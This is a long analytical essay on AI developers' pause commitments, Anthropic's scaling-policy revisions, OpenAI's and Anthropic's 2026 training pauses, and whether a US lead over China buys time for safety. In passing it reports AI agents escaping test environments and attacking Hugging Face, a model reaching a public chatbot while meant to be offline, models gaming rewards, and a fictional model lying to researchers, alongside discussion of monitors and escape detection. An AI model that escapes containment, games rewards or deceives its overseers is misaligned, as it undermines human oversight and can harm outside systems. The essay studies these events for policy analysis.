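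A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version, in October 2024, no longer required an imminent catastrophe. The exception now applied if another company had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act. The wider exception let Anthropic act on a forecast, whereas OpenAI's requires an actual release.

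Williams and Freund note that many people nevertheless took the promise to be binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. Smaller changes followed in 2025. In March Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level of danger before it had built models at the level below. In May it narrowed the security standard for its next level to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the main dangers at that level did not come from insider theft. The reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic made the change eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

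Anthropic's old policy came closest to imposing a new burden in February 2026. Under one of its thresholds, Anthropic would have to write an affirmative case if a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. The case had to set out the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and how Anthropic had dealt with them. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but it admitted that the judgement was becoming harder to make with confidence and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the commitment to pause.

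### The marginal-risk argument

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company pauses while others go ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

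Anthropic also argued that the old policy had discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, added that no one could yet implement some of the strongest security measures, those meant to withstand the most capable governments.

Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against the use of its models to make biological and chemical weapons. Protection against model theft by foreign governments, which the old policy required at a later stage, is now a recommendation to the industry.

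Anthropic's main reason is a form of the marginal-risk argument, that rivals would create the danger anyway. Truman accepted another form of it in 1950 when he decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb. Suppose five companies each run a model with an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6 per cent. If one company withdraws, that chance falls only to about 7.8 per cent, so each company can truthfully argue that its withdrawal would change little. But if all five reason this way, nobody withdraws and the chance stays at about 9.6 per cent.

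The example also assumes that the other four companies carry on exactly as before, which they can't do if they depend on copying the one that withdraws. The argument is weakest for a clear leader, because a model that nobody else can build yet adds all of its risk until a rival catches up. If rivals will soon build something worse, as a leader might reply, that is a reason to use the months before then for safety.

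Anthropic has put some limits on using competitors to justify going ahead with a high risk. When it does so, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

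Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new policy and then warmed to it. They thought a company should be honest about its limits rather than maintain commitments it would not follow, and they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They valued the new risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally. But they thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

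Their most useful observation is that Anthropic's starting point has changed. Under the old policy, the company began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. As a result, when nobody is sure what competitors are doing, the policy now favours going ahead instead of caution.

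In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed the loss of the unilateral commitment among nine criticisms of Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed flexibility. It does need some flexibility, because its 2023 policy tried to specify safeguards for models that nobody had built. But it could have rewritten the technical details and kept a simple promise to stop if it could not control the risk.

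### When Anthropic would have to wait

The remaining part of Anthropic's promise to pause is in an appendix about competitors, in a table of what the company will do in three situations. Its commitments in two of them, both involving "highly capable" models, can require a delay. In the third, where a competitor has better safeguards, Anthropic promises to try to match them but never has to delay.

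A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A dramatic acceleration of AI progress also counts. To meet this second test, Anthropic must see or expect overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, and twice as fast as in any sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Automated research must also plausibly be a large part of the reason. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A company could therefore hand most of its research to AI and still not meet the test if new ideas were becoming harder to find.

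If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company must wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or until its lead is no longer significant. If every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can already make such a case, Anthropic must wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

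One careless competitor close behind is enough to release Anthropic from both obligations, because Anthropic is then not clearly ahead and not every competitor is safe. The table therefore does not require Anthropic to wait in the situation that worries it most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the table does not cover. Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That statement does not depend on rivals, but it includes no test that an outsider could apply. Anthropic can also be cautious when no rule requires it, and in November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

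Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model when its closest competitor is six months behind. The policy does not define "soon". If Anthropic takes it to mean within a year, the promise does not apply. If it means within three months, Anthropic must wait, but only until its lead is no longer significant. The policy does not define "significant" either. If Anthropic stopped counting its lead as significant at three months, and the competitor kept its old pace, the delay would last three months at most. It would be shorter if the competitor learned from Anthropic's products or used AI to speed up its research.

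Recent leads have lasted only months. Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 and withheld them from general release until June. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said the delay had probably sacrificed much of "a several-month model lead". By early September OpenAI had released a model it considered better. In October Anthropic said GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

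Even a longer lead might not trigger the promise, because Anthropic needs clear evidence about models that its competitors may not have announced. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an unreleased system called only Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. Competitors presumably have unannounced models too. The promise doesn't apply when the evidence is unclear, so Anthropic can go ahead if it doesn't know how close its competitors are. It could instead have promised to wait unless it had clear evidence that a competitor was close. Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators work inside several companies, and they might provide some of the missing evidence if the companies let them share it.

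OpenAI's charter would solve part of this problem if OpenAI acted on it. If Anthropic came close to AGI first and OpenAI accepted it as a safety-minded project, OpenAI would stop competing. Anthropic would then be more likely to have the clear lead that its own promise requires, though Google and the Chinese developers would still be in the race.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and how development should proceed. They tell the board and the trust afterwards. The policy has no separate procedure for deciding whether Anthropic is ahead, and says only that the company will use its "best judgment". The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic has published nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026. Most of the changes were small, and some strengthened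 oversight. In April, for instance, the trust gained the power to ask for an outside review of a risk report. Anthropic must also get such a review if the report involves a highly capable model and the company has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers can criticise the decision publicly but can't block it.

The new promise also has a fault that the old one had. Declaring a model highly capable could lead to a costly delay, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to avoid doing so.

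It counts in the promise's favour that few leaders in earlier races promised in advance to give up most of a lead for safety. Baruch's plan came closest, and its conditions were no easier to meet.

### How strong the safety argument is now

How long Anthropic would have to wait depends on how hard it is to show that the risk is contained. Its risk reports are the best guide to this, although the models they cover fall short of the highly capable standard. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, points out that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but less confidently, because its best models now do so well on the tests that the results no longer show how capable they are. It also disclosed that for eleven months it had failed to notice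 a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Those filters are among the few safeguards that it promises to maintain whatever its competitors do.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the nonprofit evaluator METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

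Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Their criticism is more convincing because Anthropic could have suppressed it.

The promise to wait could apply once a model is highly capable, meaning that it can do the work of Anthropic's research staff or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. A safety case for such a model can't rest on what the model is unable to do. Anthropic accepts this, though it says an early safety case may rely heavily on such limits. It recommends very high standards of evidence at the later stage, because AI models might by then be doing much of the research behind the safety case and could manipulate the results.

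Anthropic doesn't yet have an argument of that kind and may need one soon. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written in November with much more access to private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

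## Pauses in AI training, 2023 to 2026

Stopping a model's training is a larger sacrifice than delaying its launch. Until the summer of 2026, no leading AI company had announced that it had stopped training a model for safety reasons.

The best-known request for a pause in AI training came in an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

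No leading company agreed to pause. In May Google said it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Musk had founded his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, but said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. OpenAI may therefore have met the letter's terms by accident, which wouldn't count as giving up some of its lead for caution.

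In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have said how to use the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very effectively. He compared trying to solve alignment by studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria.

This argument is convincing for alignment research, much of which requires a capable model, but less so for security. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence to contain its models during outside hacking tests. OpenAI had not been monitoring every training run in which a model could use tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Engineers could have started on both problems with the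 models of 2023. Amodei's argument also implies that a better time to slow down would come, and he wrote in the same essay that it had come.

### What changed in 2026

Amodei gave two reasons. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. In June Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

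Amodei's other reason was that in July thousands of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them had attacked Hugging Face. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the whole internet.

Staff at the leading companies had already responded with a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a system that could slow the most advanced AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, counted more than 1,100 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition within hours.

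In 1945, when Szilard and 69 others petitioned Truman about the bomb, the head of the project looked for ways to stop them. In 2026 the heads of the AI projects supported the petitioners, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. But these petitioners also asked less of the companies. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", so a company could endorse the petition without changing its own plans until a government acted. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless slowed down without waiting for a government to act.

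### OpenAI's two pauses

Companies train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it then practises tasks by trial and error and is rewarded for success. Reinforcement learning poses the greater immediate danger, because the model may be running code and using tools while its behaviour is still changing.

Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its best models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks from late July, it also paused reinforcement learning on the models it intended to release next. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs had yet to move to more secure systems. OpenAI wanted to do smaller runs first to see how the models behaved, check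 its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It gave no date for the large run and did not say how much evidence would be enough.

OpenAI said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the cost will last, because the company now watches its models at work with automated monitors that need roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity itself. If staff cannot rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the activity.

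OpenAI's research as a whole recovered quickly, if it slowed much at all. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Many of these experiments may have been small, and the figure includes work that AI agents did for the researchers. Even so, OpenAI's research did not come close to a general halt.

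The repairs also proved inadequate. On 20 September a model that should have been working offline found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. This was trivial compared with the events of July, but OpenAI had argued that the training was safe on the assumption that the model could not reach the internet at all. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. It would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and finishing another round of red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find their weaknesses).

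*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn 2026) reported the halt on 26 September. 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news service, reported in *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练* that OpenAI restarted on 1 October with its training cut off from the internet. The second pause was broader than the first but lasted no more than eleven days, even counting from the incident. Later in October, METR and Redwood Research, another outside safety group, said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had clearly restarted before its systems were fully secure, although reviewers who search hard will usually find something.

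OpenAI did give up time, plainly for safety reasons. It also thought it was ahead for at least part of this period, after the release of GPT-6 Astra. But both pauses followed accidents. Kahn reports that after July the company acknowledged dozens more cases of agents acting without permission on the internet, including some that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. OpenAI could hardly have kept training in the same environments, just as NASA could not have put another crew into the same spacecraft after the Apollo 1 fire. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do about a danger that had not yet caused an accident.

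On 28 September, the day it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It presented this as an early guideline and was still working on the rules. If it adopts them, it would have to justify continuing a run in writing, a stricter standard than in July and September, when it stopped runs only after an accident.

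### Anthropic before November

On 30 July Anthropic reported three accidents of its own, in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported another. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and most of it had resumed by 31 August. Some training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises, remained closed pending a manual check, and others pending a better version of a program that detects and blocks escape attempts.

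Some of Anthropic's earlier decisions are better evidence of caution, because no public accident had forced them. In February the company threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of the environments. That spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

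These decisions took time and staff from other work, but they did not force Anthropic to choose between safety and its commercial interests, at least over any period longer than a few months. A model that learns to cheat in training is a worse product, and a company with weak security can lose its most valuable property.

### The announcement of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of that month, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay applied to the start of training, though some headlines described it as a delayed release. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that he wanted to hold the company to a "higher standard of safety" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

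Anthropic planned to use the delay to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. As with OpenAI's summer pause, the company itself will judge whether it has done enough.

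Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, off the teams that build its models.

Anthropic will also try out a waiting period during which it won't use a new model for research into making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, explains that the period will last 14 days and begin once Anthropic has trained a model that "advances the frontier". Safety researchers could presumably use the model at once, which would give them a short head start. Amodei wants a law that would set the period at 60 to 90 days for every company.

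### How much time six weeks buys

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually at most a few months apart and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay would have used up half of a three-month lead, but only if starting a training run six weeks late also delayed the company's capabilities by six weeks.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the true delay on behalf of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used in his race model. Postponing the run would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day waiting period throughout the time when AI takes over AI research, the policy would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly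 all white-collar work by about four weeks.

The six-week delay achieves so little because Anthropic's staff can still develop better methods, run smaller experiments and improve existing models. When the postponed run starts in January, they can apply what they have learned since November, so the finished model should be somewhat better than if the run had started then. Losing two and a half days out of 42 is equivalent to working at about 94 per cent of normal speed for six weeks.

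A waiting period slows the research itself. Suppose a new model would let researchers work one and a half times as fast. If they had to wait 14 days to use it, they would do 14 days' work at the old speed instead of the equivalent of 21. Making up the other seven days' work would take them about 4.7 days at the new speed. In general, if a new model multiplies the speed of research by *r*, a wait of *w* days delays the research by *w*(1 − 1/*r*) days.

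Every new model brings another wait, so the delays add up. Three models of this kind would set Anthropic back two weeks, and six would set it back four. The delay also grows with the usefulness of each model. If a model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would set Anthropic back seven days. This estimate is far cruder than the AI Futures model, but it shows why a short wait that applies repeatedly can slow a company more than one longer delay. Postponing a single run in late 2026 has no such effect on later models.

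Lifland's higher figures assume that the waiting period applies to every small improvement in a model. This is generous, because Anthropic's version covers only models that advance the frontier, and a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count. Anthropic has also called the policy an experiment, so it may not last long enough to have these effects. With similarly generous assumptions, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of most white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

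The figure for the six-week delay, on the other hand, is probably too low. Lifland thinks the model underestimates it slightly. It covers only the postponed run, not the loss of more than 100 people from the model-building teams, which could easily slow Anthropic more. It also measures only time, so it wouldn't count the benefit if the extra security work prevented a theft of an AI model's weights. And the forecast can't show whether other companies will follow Anthropic's example, which Amodei says is much of the point.

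The AI Futures Project wants a far larger slowdown, beginning with a pause in all AI research and development as soon as possible. That might bias it against smaller steps, but Lifland praised the waiting period and called even the 14-day version "non-negligible".

Amodei's own goal is a better standard for judging the delay. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Six weeks is less than an eighth of one year, even if the whole delay counts. He expected most of the year or two to come from agreements between companies and governments, and never suggested that Anthropic could supply it alone. Until those agreements exist, Anthropic's unilateral steps provide very little of the time he says is needed.

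### Sacrifice, signal or pressure

In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The strongest support for this is its decision to withhold Mythos earlier that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is forced by circumstances in ways outsiders can't easily see.

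The November measures look more like a sacrifice than the earlier pauses, because they did not directly follow an accident. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had also recently limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Unlike a delayed launch, such a limit can slow a company's research as well as its sales.

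Investors did not seem to think the measures would hurt Anthropic much. Its shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened on 30 November and closed 15.9 per cent higher. They should have fallen if investors had expected the delay to damage the company's position. A sceptic could conclude that Anthropic had gained good publicity while giving up almost nothing, and that a company with no interest in safety could have done the same.

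But the share price is poor evidence of investors' motives. Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and rumours had spread over the weekend that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may have bought because of these rumours, or because they thought a more careful company would face fewer lawsuits and lighter regulation. Lifland's estimate is stronger evidence that the six-week delay did Anthropic little harm, because it concerns the company's progress rather than its popularity.

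Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already made a more general case for scepticism in September. He accepted that Amodei's concern was probably genuine but thought it came second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also argued that Amodei's proposals all suited Anthropic, for example by making competitors adopt tests that Anthropic was already running. That is true of some of the proposals, but it doesn't fit the waiting period very well, because a company that uses its own models heavily in research would have more to lose from that rule than a laggard would.

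Pressure on Anthropic had been growing for months. On 8 September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, writing of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone. In November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the debut. The Democrats had just won a majority in the House, and their leader had promised to make AI regulation a priority.

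Pressure probably explains the timing in November better than any new discovery about risk. It is less likely to explain the earlier pauses, although some people in the industry credited the petition with those. OpenAI itself cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model had dangerous hacking abilities. Pressure and conviction are hard to separate at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the petition. Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 people from its model-building teams suggests that it expected the safety work to matter, since a company interested only in publicity could have announced the six-week delay without moving them.

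All these accounts depend heavily on what the companies chose to disclose. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called the summer pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. Both companies have since brought in outside organizations. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Evaluators who could report a secretly resumed training run would make it easier for rivals to slow down together, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

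Karpf doubts that they would dare to. He expects evaluators with desks at Anthropic to want jobs there, and notes that bank supervisors have power only because the law gives it to them. METR's published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports counts against the worry about jobs. The worry about legal power is harder to answer, because a company that invites evaluators can ask them to leave.

### The companies that carried on

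As far as is publicly known, Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers have not announced a comparable pause in training. They had some of the same reasons to stop. Johnson reports that models from Google and Meta also escaped from test environments that summer, and employees of both companies signed the petition.

Musk, whose AI business is now part of SpaceX, and Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Musk had signed the 2023 letter while setting up a company to compete with OpenAI, so his support is weak evidence of what his own developers will do. On the day Amodei published his November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and an adjustable limit on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

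The American government was not asking for a slowdown. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, because "the Chinese won't pause". The pauses so far were too short to be much of a test of that fear. OpenAI's two stoppages totaled less than four weeks, part of the first overlapped with Anthropic's, and neither company lost its place among the leaders. A competitor six months behind could not have caught up in that time even if both companies had stopped all work.

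## Whether a democratic lead would buy time for safety

Bessent said the United States can't pause because of competition from China. Other people who are just as worried about China argue that getting further ahead of it would make a pause possible. They want a democratic lead, meaning an advantage in AI that the United States and its allies hold over authoritarian states, chiefly China.

### The case for getting further ahead

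Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to start improving itself so quickly that a lead of a few months might decide which country dominated the world. He thought that keeping such AI under control might require a six-month delay at a critical moment, or a large share of the leader's computing power. If the United States were only two months ahead, he argued, it would have "no margin at all for safety" and would almost certainly race on. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" part of that time to make the AI safe.

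Aschenbrenner thought a treaty was unrealistic while the race was close, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. He wanted to offer China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. Under the deal, China would accept limits on dangerous AI, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed a similar strategy, which it called an "entente". An alliance of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, keep them from its adversaries and build powerful AI quickly. It would then use the threat of military superiority and the offer of AI's benefits to get the adversaries to stop competing. That passage was about the survival of democracy. Amodei addressed safety in a 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter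 ChinaTalk. Schneider asked how Amodei could warn about races and also support restrictions on China. Amodei replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed", because he was worried about a race in which the United States and China were equally matched.

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a leader that must choose whether to slow down. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is only a few months ahead of China when it finds evidence that its best model has been lying to its researchers. In one ending OpenBrain races on, and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other it goes back to a less capable model, brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning people can monitor. It then builds a superintelligence that obeys its overseers. China's AI is also dangerous by then, but it is weaker, so the United States can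 strike a favourable deal with it.

Anthropic turned the argument into a policy proposal in its May 2026 paper on the rivalry with China, calling for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argued that a close race would hurry companies into releases and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also argued that Chinese companies are less careful. By 2025 only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results. When US government testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

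The paper says much more about how to get a lead than how to use one. In its good outcome for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". Democracies use the time to set international rules, but nobody slows down. This is pressing the advantage, and it would help safety only if somebody later decided to use the lead differently.

### How many months there are to spend

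In the same paper, Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, but acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had calculated in January that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. Both estimates are consistent with Amodei's remark in November that the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

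Amodei wants an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he also accepts that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. By his own figures, even the longest usual lead would provide only one extra year, and the United States would have to give up its entire lead to get it.

Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and all its companies work at half speed for a year. They make six months of progress while China makes twelve, so the lead falls to three months. Safety researchers gain six months. If the companies stopped completely for the year, researchers would gain twelve months but the United States would end up three months behind.

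Lifland thinks a much longer slowdown is necessary. He writes that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. Nobody can yet show whether he or Amodei is right, but the present lead is too short for Lifland's plan and probably too short for Amodei's.

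The lead could grow. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that found Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Another study estimated that with tighter controls the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power for AI as China. By Anthropic's account, Chinese companies have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting computers abroad and training on the answers of American models. For example, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. If the American government stopped these practices, Chinese companies would probably fall further behind.

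The lead might not grow in time. Anthropic hoped for a longer one by 2028, but the takeover of the internet that Amodei warned of in September could come by the autumn of 2027. If he is right, the first serious danger will arrive while the lead is still short.

Waiting for a longer lead also makes it harder to stop. In AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States leads China by two months in August 2027, and AI is speeding up research 25-fold in the United States and tenfold in China. Each week of full-speed work then adds to the American lead, and a pause would give up that gain.

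### Competition inside the United States

No single company can use all of a national lead to slow down for safety. Suppose the best American company is nine months ahead of China but only two months ahead of another American company. If it stops for three months, the United States still leads China, but the company has lost first place. Its managers will therefore think they have less than two months to spare, however far behind China is.

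In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the government solves this problem by combining the leading American AI projects under OpenBrain. The group's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two American rivals that are each only one month behind, because several real companies were competing for the lead by the start of 2026. This is closer to the situation in December 2026, and it leaves the leader with almost no margin.

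Anthropic's promise to wait would lapse if a close competitor in such a race was careless. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026 without any agreement, but only for weeks.

To use the national lead for safety, the companies would have to slow down together. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, describe several obstacles. The companies haven't agreed on what slowing down means. It could mean limiting what models can do, computing power, or the share of that power used to develop new models. The companies would also need a way to check on one another, and research on how to do this is at an early stage. The government would have to remove legal barriers to cooperation and write the agreement into law, because if one major company refused to join, almost as much risk would remain. Some lawyers think the president could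 use competition law to stop the companies from coordinating.

Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the American lead. Companies that all slowed down by the same amount would keep their commercial advantage, but the United States would keep its lead only if China slowed down too. An agreement confined to democracies would remove the danger of being overtaken by another American company, but the slowdown would use up the lead over China.

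### What Washington has done with its lead

The United States has stayed ahead in AI since 2022, and its government has worked hard to keep that lead. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it tightened the rules in each of the next two years. The controls were meant to slow China. They cost American chipmakers some sales but did not require American AI developers to slow down, so they are not evidence that the government would use a lead to be more cautious.

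In December 2025 an Anthropic executive, Tarun Chhabra (2025), told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Six days later President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip far better than those it had been allowed to sell to China, to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25 per cent of the revenue. Supporters of the sales argued that they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. The government was thus willing to risk part of the American lead for commercial and strategic reasons unrelated to AI safety.

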